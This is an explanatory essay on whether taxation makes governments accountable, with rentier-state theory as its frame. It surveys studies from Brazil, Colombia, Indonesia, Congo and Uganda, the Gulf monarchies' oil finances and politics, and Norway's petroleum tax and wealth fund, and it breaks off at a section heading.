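Brazil's federal government gives each municipality a transfer that depends on its population, and the amount jumps at certain thresholds. A town of 10,188 people has a weight of 0.6 in the formula, and one more resident raises it to 0.8. Towns just above and just below a threshold should otherwise be similar, so if corruption is higher just above it, the extra money is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

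Fernanda Brollo and colleagues (2013), in an article also called *The Political Resource Curse*, combined these thresholds with federal audit reports on municipalities picked by lottery. A 10 per cent rise in transfers made corruption about 5 percentage points more common, and serious corruption about 7 points more common. Mayors also faced less educated opponents and were more likely to win re-election. Brollo and colleagues argue that a mayor with a bigger budget can steal more and still give voters the services they expect.

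Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) studied Brazilian towns that receive royalties from offshore oil. Offshore platforms do little for the nearest town's economy, so the royalties mainly affect the town government. The towns reported spending much more on public services, but services and household incomes improved far less than the reported spending would suggest, if at all. Claudio Ferraz and Joana Monteiro found that oil royalties helped mayors win re-election at first, but that this advantage later disappeared. Voters may have needed a few years to notice that they were getting little for the money.

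These studies compare towns that have more money with towns that have less. They don't show whether the source of the money matters, because a mayor might waste extra tax revenue just as readily. To test fiscal contract theory, a researcher has to compare a windfall with a similar rise in tax revenue.

### Windfalls compared with taxes

Lucie Gadenne (2017) made this comparison in *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?*, using a programme that helped Brazilian municipalities collect their own taxes. Municipalities joined at different times, and their tax revenue rose after they joined. They spent the extra revenue on more and better school buildings and equipment. Increases in federal grants, which they could spend just as freely, had no effect on any measure of local infrastructure.

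Luis Martínez found something similar in Colombia, where property tax receipts rise when the authorities update the official values of land and buildings, and oil royalties rise and fall with the world oil price. Extra property tax improved local services more than extra royalties did. Extra royalties, unlike extra property tax, also made the authorities more likely to discipline the mayor for misconduct.

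Both results support the theory, but each has another possible explanation. A mayor who joins a programme to collect more tax may already be planning to improve the schools. A higher property valuation brings in money every year, but royalties that follow the oil price may be gone in two years, so a mayor might reasonably hesitate to hire teachers with them.

In Norway the source of the money seems to matter less. Lars-Erik Borge, Pernille Parmer and Ragnar Torvik (2015) studied municipalities that earn money from hydropower, which depends largely on how steep the rivers are and how much it rains. Municipalities with more revenue provided services less efficiently, but hydropower income reduced efficiency no more than other revenue did. However, Norwegian municipalities have little freedom to set their own income tax rate, so residents may not connect the tax they pay with what their local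 government does.

Some Argentine provinces receive very large federal transfers for their size and hardly tax their residents. Carlos Gervasoni (2010) found that these provinces were less democratic than the others, with weaker opposition and fewer checks on the governor. Using 73 years of data, Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe (2008) found that American states that depended more on natural resources had less competitive elections.

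Neither study isolates the effect of the source of money as well as studies that use a population threshold do. A president may send extra money to a province because its governor is already powerful and loyal. Gervasoni also thinks the pattern arises mainly because heavy provincial spending leaves few people economically independent of the government. If so, low taxes would have little to do with it.

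### A simulated tax in Indonesia

Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, directly tested whether paying a tax makes people more demanding. In the months before a local election in 2010, interviewers visited 1,863 people at home in 93 villages in Blora, an Indonesian district that has oil and gas and gets most of its money from the central government.

One group earned 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40, for taking part and had to hand over 4,000 as a simulated tax to the district government. The other group earned 10,000 and paid no tax, so both ended up with the same amount. The interviewer then put 10,000 rupiah on a board to represent the district's income per resident. For the first group, 4,000 of this stood for taxes. For the second, 8,000 stood for central transfers, oil and gas money and other windfalls.

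Half of each group also learned how the district had spent its budget. About 30 per cent had gone directly to programmes and services for citizens, much less than people had believed.

Afterwards, Paler asked people whether they wanted to learn more about the budget. They also received a postcard to tell the district government either that they were satisfied or that it should do better. Returning the card meant walking to a mailbox, which took about ten minutes on average.

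| | Windfall group | Tax group |
|---|---|---|
| **Without spending figures** | | |
| Wanted to learn more about the budget | 73% | 77% |
| Returned the postcard | 77% | 78% |
| Asked for better government, minus those satisfied | 71% | 77% |
| **With spending figures** | | |
| Wanted to learn more about the budget | 79% | 85% |
| Returned the postcard | 80% | 79% |
| Asked for better government, minus those satisfied | 78% | 75% |

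Across both halves, the tax made people 5 percentage points more willing to follow the budget, a little under half the gap between people who had finished primary school and those who had not. The tax did not make them more likely to return the postcard. It made them more critical of the government only if they had not seen the spending figures, and it had no significant effect on criticism in the sample as a whole.

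Seeing the spending figures made the windfall group about as critical as the tax group. This counts against the idea that people do not mind waste if the money was never theirs. It also suggests that publishing the accounts can prompt some of the scrutiny that fiscal contract theory attributes to taxation, a point Paler stresses in the published version, *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013).

But most people in the windfall group were taxpayers too. About 93 per cent of households in the experiment had paid some tax in the previous year, usually a small charge for street lighting or property. The exercise mostly changed how important people thought taxes were to the district. Paler found that people who thought taxes made up more of the budget felt more strongly that it belonged to them.

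Loomas and colleagues reran Paler's analysis in 2022 with the original data and code. They reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications. This supports the calculations, but rerunning the same data cannot show whether people in another district would react the same way.

### A real tax in Congo

Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a real tax. In 2016 the provincial government of Kasaï-Central, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began collecting property tax from ordinary residents of the city of Kananga. Collectors visited neighbourhoods chosen at random from 356. They went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the wall of the house and asked for the money on the spot. The tax was about $2 per household, roughly the median daily income, according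 to a World Bank blog post. Owners in the other neighbourhoods were still supposed to go and pay the tax themselves, but almost none did.

The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent. Weigel then recorded who came to public meetings with officials and who left a written evaluation of the government in a drop box in the city centre. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, more likely to do either, which implies a rise from roughly 16 to 21 per cent. Travel and lost time cost the average participant about as much as the household earned in a day. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visit, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

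Most people in the taxed neighbourhoods did not pay, and those who did were no more likely to participate than those who did not. Participation was instead associated with having been registered as a taxpayer. This looks like bargaining, since most comments at the meetings were demands for better services or more say in return for paying in future. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion, "so why should we pay?"

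Weigel notes that bargaining does not explain why some people took part after they had paid, since they had nothing left to withhold. They may have been thinking about next year's tax. But the campaign also led people to believe that the government collected more money, lost less of it to theft and had more of a duty to provide services. Participation rose most in neighbourhoods that had seen little of the state, perhaps because the collectors were the first sign that complaining to it might be worthwhile. If this was the main reason people took part, a government might get a similar response by registering them for a cash payment.

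Weigel's experiment is the strongest evidence for fiscal contract theory of these trials, because the tax, the collectors and the meetings were all real. It shows that people asked for more from the government, but not that officials conceded anything, which is the other half of the bargain. IGC's *Progressivity, fairness, and tax capacity* describes another trial in the same province, which compares neighbourhoods with different property tax rates and measures attitudes towards the government, among other outcomes.

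### Loss aversion

In 2012 investigators in Uganda found that almost $20 million of foreign aid had vanished from accounts in the prime minister's office. Donors cut $300 million of aid, but newspapers reported no protests. In the same year, market traders in the town of Lira, who pay fees to the council, dumped rotting rubbish outside city hall because the council had stopped collecting it. The council soon resumed collection. *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin 2016) uses these cases to introduce a psychological explanation of why taxes might matter.

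People generally mind losing something more than they mind failing to gain it, which psychologists call loss aversion. Martin assumes that citizens compare what they end up with to their income before tax. They would then see stolen tax money as a loss and stolen oil money as a missed gain.

Here is a simplified version of Martin's model with invented numbers. A government has 10 to spend per citizen and provides services worth G, while officials keep the rest. Losses hurt twice as much as missed gains, and a citizen punishes the government if the harm is greater than 6, the cost of doing so. If the money came from oil, the citizen punishes when

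10 − G > 6,

which means when services are worth less than 4. If the money came from the citizen's taxes, the condition is

2(10 − G) > 6,

so the citizen punishes when services are worth less than 7. A taxed citizen therefore tolerates much less theft, although the amount stolen is the same.

Martin tested this with games in Kampala in 2012 and 2013. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda* puts the sample at 371 residents. One player, the leader, divided a fund between himself and another player, the citizen, who could pay to punish him. The fund came either from a tax on the citizen or from outside. Each pair played only once, so citizens gained nothing from punishing except satisfaction. The smallest share citizens would accept was about 13 per cent higher when they had paid the tax. Among wage-earning adult men, the people with the most experience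 of taxation in Uganda, the difference was 30 per cent.

*Accountability and taxation*, which repeats and extends Martin's game online, points out another possible explanation, which is that a tax might change what people consider fair or make them think about fairness more. To test for this, Martin let an observer who had paid nothing decide whether to punish the leader. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, an observer who believed that taxpayers deserve better treatment should punish more when the citizen had paid a tax, whereas loss aversion predicts no difference. Martin reports that the additional experiments supported loss aversion.

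Because of loss aversion, taxation could strengthen accountability even among wage earners, who cannot easily refuse to pay. This explanation fits the Kananga results less well, because people there who had paid nothing participated as much as people who had paid. The loss also has to be visible. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues argue in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* that taxes hidden in prices do less for accountability than taxes people pay directly, and report that countries that rely on hidden taxes tend to have less accountable governments.

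### Hearing about revenue without paying it

People seem to react much less when they only hear where the government's money comes from. In *On Revenues and Accountability* (2018), de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues surveyed representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. Interviewers told people that the government would soon receive a large sum, and varied whether they said it would come from taxes, oil or foreign aid. They then invited people to sign an anti-corruption petition, send a text message in support of it and donate money to a group that promotes good government.

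More than half of the people signed and about half donated, so they were hardly indifferent. But they were no more likely to act if the money would come from taxes. The researchers ran a similar experiment on more than 500 members of parliament, who also saw little difference between the three sources. The published article used the wrong version of the survey data, but *Erratum* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2019) reports that the correct data, with a sample of 3,566, gave nearly identical estimates.

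Part of the reason may be that most people in these countries pay tax mainly through the prices of goods, so they do not know how much they pay. The published article, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, also suggests that people feel oil and aid belong to them anyway.

*Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared oil revenue with aid in six experiments in the two countries. These were two surveys, three laboratory games and a more elaborate survey in Uganda in 2018. On scales from 0 to 100, the average difference between oil and aid was less than 1 point in each type of experiment. This suggests that people hold governments to much the same standard for both, although donors may supervise aid more closely than anyone supervises oil revenue.

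The 2018 survey also had a control group, which is more useful for testing rentier state theory. Some people were told how much oil money the government had received over ten years and what this came to per village and per household. They were no less willing to write to a senior politician, ask for budget information or support a good-government group than the control group, which was told nothing about revenue. The same was true of people told about aid. If knowing about windfalls were enough to make citizens passive, people told about them should have been less demanding than the control group.

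Taxes did make a difference in the laboratory, where people had to hand over money. In *Owning It*, De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) ran a version of Martin's game in which citizens either earned 10 units and paid 5 in tax, or earned 5 and paid nothing. In both cases the leader had 10 units to divide, and the citizen could punish the leader by giving up 1 unit to take 4 from them. Taxed citizens demanded 0.42 units more to refrain from punishing the leader. Citizens typically demanded between 4 and 5.5 units, so this was a rise of roughly a tenth, a little less than Martin had found.

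The same researchers produced an equally large effect without any tax by telling citizens that 5 of the 10 units were their own share of the country's oil money. Citizens then demanded 0.44 units more, compared with 0.40 more when the money was aid. Telling them only that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans had no effect. People apparently became more demanding because they thought some of the money was personally theirs, and paying a tax was only one way to make them think so.

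This feeling was much harder to turn into political action. In a survey of about 850 heads of household in Uganda, interviewers worked out what each household would have received if the government had shared out ten years of oil or aid money equally, much as Alaska does with part of its oil income. People then planned how they would have spent it. This strengthened their sense that the money was theirs by about 0.3 standard deviations, but their willingness to support an anti-corruption group, contact national politicians or pay for budget information rose by only 0.02 to 0.04, which could easily have been due to chance.

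People who had doubted they could influence the government seemed to become more active, by about 0.2 standard deviations, while the others became slightly less active. Neither change was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the large sums may have disheartened some people. A personal share of public AI wealth could have the same mixed result if people came to see the money as theirs but still thought complaining about it was pointless.

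Being asked to pay may matter more than knowing where the government's money comes from, which would explain most of the conflict between these experiments. The tax had some effect in Blora, Kananga and the laboratories, where people were asked to pay, and none in the surveys, where they only heard about it. Even where people were asked, the effects were large enough to take seriously but too small to explain on their own why some governments answer to their citizens and others do not.

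### From a town to a whole state

Comparisons between towns have a blind spot that comes from their main strength. Suppose that accountability in town i is

Aᵢ = N + bWᵢ,

where N is the effect of the national government, Wᵢ is the town's windfall and b is the effect of that windfall. When a researcher subtracts one town from another, N disappears, as intended. But if oil money has made the national government less answerable to everyone, N is lower in every town, and no comparison between towns can reveal it.

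A mayor with a windfall, unlike a king with one, cannot command the army, appoint the country's judges or cancel the next election. In Brazil, the mayor may also have to explain the accounts to federal auditors. Residents still pay national taxes and can vote for national politicians who might act against local corruption. Local studies are therefore good evidence about waste and corruption under a state that still taxes its citizens, but they provide little evidence about whether a state would remain democratic if it stopped taxing them.

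The experiments involved tiny sums. Paler's simulated tax was about 40 cents, and Kananga's real one was about $2. A tax that took a third of someone's wages might provoke a stronger reaction, or people might be so used to it that they no longer noticed it. Paler gave people a day to return their postcards, and even Weigel's eight months is short compared with the decades English taxpayers took to build up Parliament's power. None of the experiments lasted long enough for people to form the unions, parties or taxpayers' associations that might make their demands hard to ignore.

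The experiments also added a tax, or pretended to, whereas an AI-funded government would take one away. Removing a tax need not reverse the effect of adding one, since people would keep their votes and organisations. The closest case in these studies is Uganda's abolition of its graduated tax, which all adult men had to pay or face prison. The government ended it in 2006, after the opposition had made it a campaign issue. According to Martin, many local observers believe that Ugandans have demanded less of their government since then. But Uganda abolished the tax everywhere at once, so researchers cannot compare districts with and without it.

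## The Gulf monarchies

Much of rentier state theory came from studying the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Oman and Bahrain. These countries also account for a good deal of the statistical link between oil and autocracy since 1980. They differ widely in how much oil money they have per citizen and in how much say their citizens have had in government. On a simple reading of the theory, citizens should have had the least say where oil money per citizen was highest.

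### How the governments get their money

The table gives Saudi Arabia's actual revenue for 2025, an estimate for the Emirates, and budgets for 2026 (2026–27 in Kuwait) for the rest.

| Country | Oil and gas share of revenue | Oil and gas revenue per citizen | Value added tax | National assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 78% | Over $100,000 | None | Appointed |
| Emirates | Perhaps half | About $70,000 | 5% | Advisory, half elected by voters the rulers select |
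| Kuwait | 79% | About $28,000 | None | Suspended since 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | 55% | About $8,000 | 15% | Appointed |
| Oman | 67% | About $7,000 | 5% | Elected lower house with limited powers |
| Bahrain | Just under half | Under $10,000 | 10% | Elected lower house without the main opposition parties |

The Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Quarterly Budget Performance Report* puts oil revenue at 606.5 billion riyals out of total revenue of 1,111.8 billion. The figures for Qatar come from its Government Communications Office's *His Highness the Amir Approves 2026 General Budget*, those for Oman from PwC's *Oman Budget 2026*, and those for Kuwait from Arab Times' *Kuwait forecasts KD 9.8 bln budget deficit amid oil drop*. GDN Online reported that Bahrain's government expected non-oil revenue to overtake oil revenue in 2026 for the first time.

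The Emirates are harder to classify, because each of the seven emirates owns its oil and Abu Dhabi has nearly all of it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts total government revenue there at 28.4 per cent of GDP in 2025. In the table, half of this is assumed to have come from oil.

The amounts per citizen are rough. They are based on about 0.4 million citizens in Qatar, 1.1 million in the Emirates, 1.5 million in Kuwait, 3 million in Oman and 20 million in Saudi Arabia, and exclude foreign residents, who have little claim on the money. Kuwait and Qatar budget cautiously, assuming oil prices of $57 and $55 a barrel.

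The war between Iran and the United States and Israel has since upset some of these plans. It closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, and Oxford Economics' *Iran war set to push GCC economies into recession* (2026) noted that Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and the Emirates could not reroute their oil and gas. Qatar's oil and gas revenue fell to 32.7 billion riyals in the first quarter, from 42.5 billion a year earlier, according to Maher and Abouhassira's *Qatar budget deficit hits $2.83bln as oil, gas revenue drops* (2026).

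### What citizens receive

Citizens get much of their share of the oil money as salaries. The Kuwaiti state employs nearly all Kuwaitis, according to the IMF (2026), and pays them much more than private firms would. Salaries and subsidies make up 76 per cent of Kuwait's planned spending. Fuel subsidies alone will cost 1.77 billion dinars, The Times Kuwait reported. That is nearly three times the 0.6 billion the government collected in taxes and fees in 2024–25, according to Al Majalla's *Kuwait's budget deficit shrinks without public spending cuts*. In Saudi Arabia, public-sector pay made up 41 per cent of government spending in 2025.

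Bahrain has less to spend but still provides free education and health care. During the war it used public unemployment funds to pay $249 million in April salaries for Bahrainis working in the private sector, according to PwC's *Middle East Economy Watch*.

Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in all six countries. They make up nearly nine-tenths of residents in Qatar and the Emirates, about two-thirds in Kuwait, roughly half in Bahrain and about two-fifths in Saudi Arabia and Oman. Few can become citizens, vote or get a secure government job, and most have to leave if they lose their right to work. An account of what these states give their citizens therefore leaves out a large part of the population, and most of it in Qatar, the Emirates and Kuwait.

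### The merchants who stopped paying

Before oil, Gulf rulers lived mainly on customs duties and taxes on pearling, so they depended on merchants. Around 1910, several of Kuwait's leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain in protest at new taxes, and the ruler gave way to get them back. Bates and Lien's model predicts almost exactly this outcome when a ruler taxes owners of mobile assets.

The political scientist Jill Crystal argues in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that oil ended this relationship in Kuwait and Qatar. The merchants had pressed their claims on the state more effectively than any other group. Once the rulers had oil money, the merchants withdrew from formal politics under a tacit arrangement, "a trade of wealth for formal power". They got contracts and a protected place in business, and the rulers decided policy without them.

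Qatar had also depended on pearling, but its merchants were fewer and weaker than Kuwait's. Crystal finds that although oil brought similar policies to both countries, Qatar's ruler came to dominate the merchants far more thoroughly. Conditions before oil therefore continued to matter, much as Wiens argues they did in Norway and Canada.

Crystal's history is good evidence that oil can end a fiscal contract, but that contract covered only a small elite. It also leaves the puzzle of why Kuwait's merchants stayed interested in government when the ruler stopped needing their taxes. In 1938, when he had begun to receive payments from an oil company, leading merchants elected a legislative council that tried to take control of this income. He dissolved it within about six months. The merchants evidently thought the oil money was worth demanding a say over, even though it had not come from them.

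### Why Kuwait had a parliament

From 1963 Kuwait also had an elected National Assembly, which gave many more people a say than the merchants' bargaining had, though women could not vote until 2005. The Assembly could pass laws and question ministers, as the Arab Reform Initiative's *With Parliamentary Suspension, Kuwait Has More to Gain Than Lose* (2024) describes. No other Gulf monarchy had a parliament with such powers. Yet Kuwait's oil income per citizen was several times that of Saudi Arabia, which had no elected assembly.

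Michael Herb explains Gulf politics mainly by causes other than oil, and his statistical work also questions oil's effect. In *All in the Family* (1999), he argued that these monarchies survived because the ruling families divided the important ministries among themselves. Relatives who run the army, the police and the foreign ministry can prevent coups and settle disputes over the succession, and all of them stand to lose if the dynasty falls. The shah of Iran had plenty of oil money, but his relatives did not run the important ministries, and he lost power in 1979.

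Herb's *The Wages of Oil* (2015) compares Kuwait with the Emirates and traces Kuwait's parliament to the country's independence in 1961, when Iraq claimed all of its territory. The emir needed support at home and abroad, and an elected assembly helped him win it. The Emirates faced no comparable claim when they became independent ten years later.

Later events fit this explanation fairly well. The emir suspended the Assembly in 1976. Newspapers and civil society groups objected, and after the Iranian revolution a strong Shia movement emerged in Kuwait, according to New Lines Magazine's *Speculation Is Rife About the Future of Kuwait's Parliament*. The Assembly returned in the early 1980s, but another emir closed it in 1986. Four years later Iraq invaded, and the exiled ruling family met prominent Kuwaitis in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power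 in Kuwait* attributes the election of October 1992 to that meeting and American pressure.

Kuwait's rulers made concessions when they needed loyalty and foreign protection, even though they hardly taxed anyone at the time. This is a serious problem for the claim that representation depends on taxation, but less of one for Wiens's broader claim that governments respond to people who can withhold something the government needs.

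Once established, Kuwait's Assembly helped keep taxes low. Its members resisted a value added tax and laws that would let the government borrow more. Most of their voters worked for the state and had much to gain from public salaries but little from a larger private sector, which would mainly hire foreigners. Herb argues that this is why Kuwait's economy developed so differently from that of Dubai, where the ruler could favour business without asking voters.

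### The suspension of 2024

Relations between the Assembly and the government were poor for years before the suspension. Kuwait held ten elections in the 18 years after 2006, and only one parliament lasted a full term. On 10 May 2024, a few weeks after the latest election, Emir Mishal dissolved the Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) notes that legislators no longer had to review his decrees.

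Some Kuwaitis thought he had good reason. Al-Majed, in *Kuwait needs political stability to implement reforms*, accuses Assembly members of abusing their powers, and the Arab Reform Initiative paper argues that the country could benefit from a pause. These critics considered the Assembly obstructive, so they would not see its loss as purely a setback for good government.

Oil helps to explain why the emir could act so easily against the Assembly in 2024. Taxes and fees supplied less than 3 per cent of Kuwait's revenue, so Kuwaitis who objected had almost no payments to withhold. The English Parliament of the 1690s, by contrast, could cut off most of the king's income. Oil does not explain why the emir chose to act, since his predecessors had just as much of it and mostly put up with the Assembly.

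The emir has since used his powers to change who can vote and stand for office. In August 2026, Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) reported a decree-law that bars naturalised citizens from voting or standing for any parliamentary body. If the Assembly returns, it will answer to fewer voters.

### Bahrain's smaller fortune

Bahrain's government has far less wealth to draw on than Kuwait's. In 2023 Bahrain's gross foreign assets equalled 90 per cent of GDP, compared with 760 per cent in Kuwait, according to Gulf Times' *Resilience amid the downsides*. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500, and free basic food for more than a year. Bahrain's king offered each family 1,000 Bahraini dinars, about $2,650.

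Mass protests began in Bahrain within days. The government crushed them with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces, and later dissolved the main opposition parties. Kuwait also had large protests that year, but there the prime minister resigned and voters elected a new assembly.

This comparison suggests that oil money buys support, since the government with less of it relied more on force. It fits poorly with the idea that a government short of oil money has to share power. There are also other explanations. Bahrain's ruling family is Sunni and most of its citizens are thought to be Shia, so the family may have feared that a powerful parliament would end its rule. The family also had a rich protector in Saudi Arabia. BTI's *Country Report 2026* (2026) notes that the two monarchies share an interest in Sunni dominance, and that the Saudi state oil company runs the oil field the two countries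 share. Bahrain's king could turn to Saudi Arabia for money and soldiers that a more isolated ruler might have had to seek from his subjects.

A defender of rentier state theory could say that comparing the six countries with one another is the wrong test. In the earlier example of the ruler and his traders, extra oil money made no difference once he had enough to do without a council. If all six governments were past that point for most of the last fifty years, differences between them must have other causes. That defence is fair, but it means a Gulf state's oil income is of little help in predicting how much say its citizens will have.

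### Taxes without representation

The fall in oil prices after 2014 created a better test, because some of these governments began to tax people who had paid very little before. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates introduced a 5 per cent value added tax in 2018, and Saudi Arabia raised its rate to 15 per cent in July 2020. Bahrain and Oman introduced value added taxes later. The Emirates began taxing company profits at 9 per cent in 2023. Oman plans to introduce the Gulf's first personal income tax in January 2028. It would take 5 per cent of annual income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000), a threshold that would exempt nearly everyone.

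Saudi Arabia has changed most. Non-oil revenue has tripled since the government launched its Vision 2030 economic plan in 2016, and now covers 36 per cent of spending, up from 17 per cent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Eyes $1 Trillion in Investment Opportunities as Non-Oil Revenues Triple* (2026).

None of these governments has given citizens a greater formal say in return. Saudi Arabia's consultative council is still appointed, and the country has held no municipal elections since 2015. Qatar came closest to granting representation, although it has no value added tax and was one of the two monarchies that had taxed their people least. It held its first election for two-thirds of its own council in 2021, then abolished such elections after a referendum in 2024.

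Bahrain's tax changes look more like a bargain. An early proposal for a "sweet and sin tax" was unpopular, according to GDN Online, and the government prepared taxes on profits and carbon emissions instead. Its later package included higher utility prices and a 10 per cent tax on larger companies' profits, due in 2027. Gulf International Forum describes months of consensus-building between the government and parliament beforehand. OGN's *Bahrain unveils special reform package to bolster public finances* reports that the cabinet left electricity and water prices unchanged for the first two bands of use in citizens' main homes. Members of parliament may have won better terms for citizens, but they gained no new powers, and the main opposition had no seats.

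Demands are harder to observe than concessions, because people in most of these countries can go to prison for making them. Protesters who made demands openly usually asked for work or money. In May 2021, a month after Oman introduced value added tax, unemployed people demonstrated in several towns. The sultan promised up to 32,000 jobs.

Saudi Arabia's first tax rise also came with compensation. In January 2018, days after the tax took effect, King Salman granted public employees an extra 1,000 riyals a month. The government cancelled the allowance in 2020, shortly before it tripled the tax, and Saudis had no way to make the king keep paying it.

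### Too early to tell?

Defenders of fiscal contract theory can reasonably argue that it is too early to judge the theory by Saudi Arabia. The country has had value added tax for less than nine years, and the English Parliament took centuries to gain control of public money. Oil still supplies most Saudi revenue. The new taxes are mostly hidden in prices, and De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues expect such taxes to do less for accountability than taxes people pay directly. Foreigners also pay a good part of the new taxes. The 294 billion riyals that Saudi Arabia raised from taxes on goods and services in 2025 include a levy on expatriates, who cannot credibly demand a parliament, though they can respond by leaving.

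Saudi rulers could also borrow when oil money ran short. Oil revenue fell by 150 billion riyals in 2025, or 20 per cent, and the government covered its whole deficit of 277 billion with loans. Public debt rose from 1,216 billion to 1,519 billion riyals in a year. If lenders become less willing to lend, the rulers should have more reason to bargain with citizens over taxes.

The case against the theory is that a large change in Saudi revenue has not visibly made the government more answerable to its citizens. Non-oil income rose to 45 per cent of revenue while the government became less tolerant of dissent. If supporters can always say the effect needs another twenty years, no evidence from the Gulf could count against the theory.

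The simple version of the theory, that taxing people forces a ruler to give them a say, has failed here so far. Bates and Lien's more exact version, which predicts concessions only to people who can withhold revenue, has done better. Saudi shoppers cannot easily avoid a tax on groceries. Firms in the Emirates can move elsewhere, which gives them some influence without a vote, and they have received low tax rates, full foreign ownership and long-term visas for their staff. Oman's income tax will be a slightly better test, because high earners will know what they pay and some could leave. But it will affect so few people that even a successful bargain might give a voice only to the rich.

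AI could end the experiment early. Gulf state funds have bought stakes in AI firms and are financing data centres, and dividends from these would be non-tax revenue, like oil income. But to replace its 2025 oil revenue, Saudi Arabia would need about $3.2 trillion in investments earning 5 per cent. In the published breakdowns of Qatar's and Oman's 2026 budgets, oil and gas still supply most of the revenue, and AI has no separate line.

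### Well provided for, without a say

Gulf citizens are mostly well provided for, which shows that people can lose their political voice without being materially neglected. A Kuwaiti with a government job, cheap fuel and free health care did not become poor when the emir suspended the Assembly. Saudi Arabia's 2027 budget allocates 544 billion of its 1,390 billion riyals to education, health, social development and municipal services, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). Kuwait's government found it politically hard to cut public pay even without a parliament, according to The New Arab's *Kuwait mulls new taxes to lower its growing budget deficit*.

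But citizens have little protection if the ruler's priorities change. The same Saudi budget makes the military the largest item and cuts health and social development by 16 per cent from an unusually high level in 2026, according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026). These choices may be a sensible response to a war, but Saudis could not vote on them.

A ruler can also reduce the number of people he provides for. Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024, and The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026) reports that the August 2026 amendments widened the grounds for revocation. People who lose their citizenship can lose the vote and the benefits that depend on citizenship, and Kuwait currently has no parliament where anyone could object on their behalf.

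## Norway and Alaska

Norway's government receives about 130,000 kroner (well over $10,000) of oil and gas revenue a year for each resident, more than Saudi Arabia receives for each citizen. Norwegians can still vote their government out, and last did so in 2021. Alaska's state government has drawn most of its revenue from oil, or from investments it bought with oil money, for nearly fifty years, and its elections are still competitive. Critics of the political resource curse theory often cite both cases, but Norway kept taxing its citizens heavily, while Alaska abolished its income tax and began to pay residents a dividend.

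### From the oilfield to the Norwegian budget

Norway's oil money goes through several steps before the government can spend any of it, starting with a tax. Oil companies pay the ordinary 22 per cent tax on profits and then a special tax of 71.8 per cent on what is left, as Norskpetroleum's *The petroleum tax system* explains. On a profit of 100, the state takes

22 + 0.718 × (100 − 22) ≈ 78.

A rate this high would normally discourage investment. Norway mostly avoids this by also bearing about 78 per cent of the costs. Companies deduct investments from the special tax immediately, and the state refunds the special tax value of any losses. Suppose a field costs 100 to develop and brings in 120. After tax the company has in effect paid 22 and received 26.4, so it still earns about 20 per cent on its own money. The state gets most of the rent, and companies still have reason to develop fields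 that would be worth developing without the tax.

Companies could also shrink their taxable profits by selling oil cheaply to their own branches abroad, as the Seven Sisters once did. To prevent this, a public board can set the oil prices that companies must use when they calculate tax on such sales.

The state also owns much of the industry. It holds direct stakes in oilfields and pipelines, paying its share of the costs and receiving its share of the income, and it owns 67 per cent of the oil company Equinor. Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues* put the state's net petroleum income at 656 billion kroner in 2025. Taxes on profits supplied 373 billion of this, the direct stakes 239 billion and Equinor's dividends 35 billion.

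By law, all of this net income goes into a sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, and only parliament can decide to transfer money from the fund to the budget, according to the Norwegian government's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. The finance ministry is responsible for the fund, and the central bank invests it abroad. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) reported that the fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026. That is over $2 trillion, or about 3.9 million kroner per resident.

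Most of the fund's growth no longer comes from new oil money. It received 89 billion kroner from the state in the first half of 2026 but earned 1,753 billion on its investments, 72 per cent of which were in shares, according to NBIM's *The investments*.

Since 2001 a guideline has limited how much of the fund the government may spend. Over time, spending should match the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government first put at 4 per cent a year and lowered to 3 per cent in 2017. In normal years the finance ministry aims for about 2.7 per cent, so that it can spend more in a crisis.

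The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) shows how this worked out for 2026.

| Central government budget for 2026 | Billion kroner |
|---|---|
| Taxes on the mainland economy (everything except oil, gas and shipping) | 1,566 |
| Other non-oil revenue | 158 |
| Transfer from the fund | 466 |
| **Spending, excluding petroleum activities** | **2,191** |

The fund's share is larger than the table shows, because a change in how employers pass on income tax made tax revenue unusually high in 2026. After adjusting for this and for the state of the economy, the ministry expected to use 579 billion kroner of fund money. The Norwegian government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* put the fund's share of spending at 26.8 per cent, up from 21.5 per cent in 2024. Even without the one-off gain, mainland taxes still pay for about two-thirds of spending.

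### Why oil did not weaken Norwegian democracy

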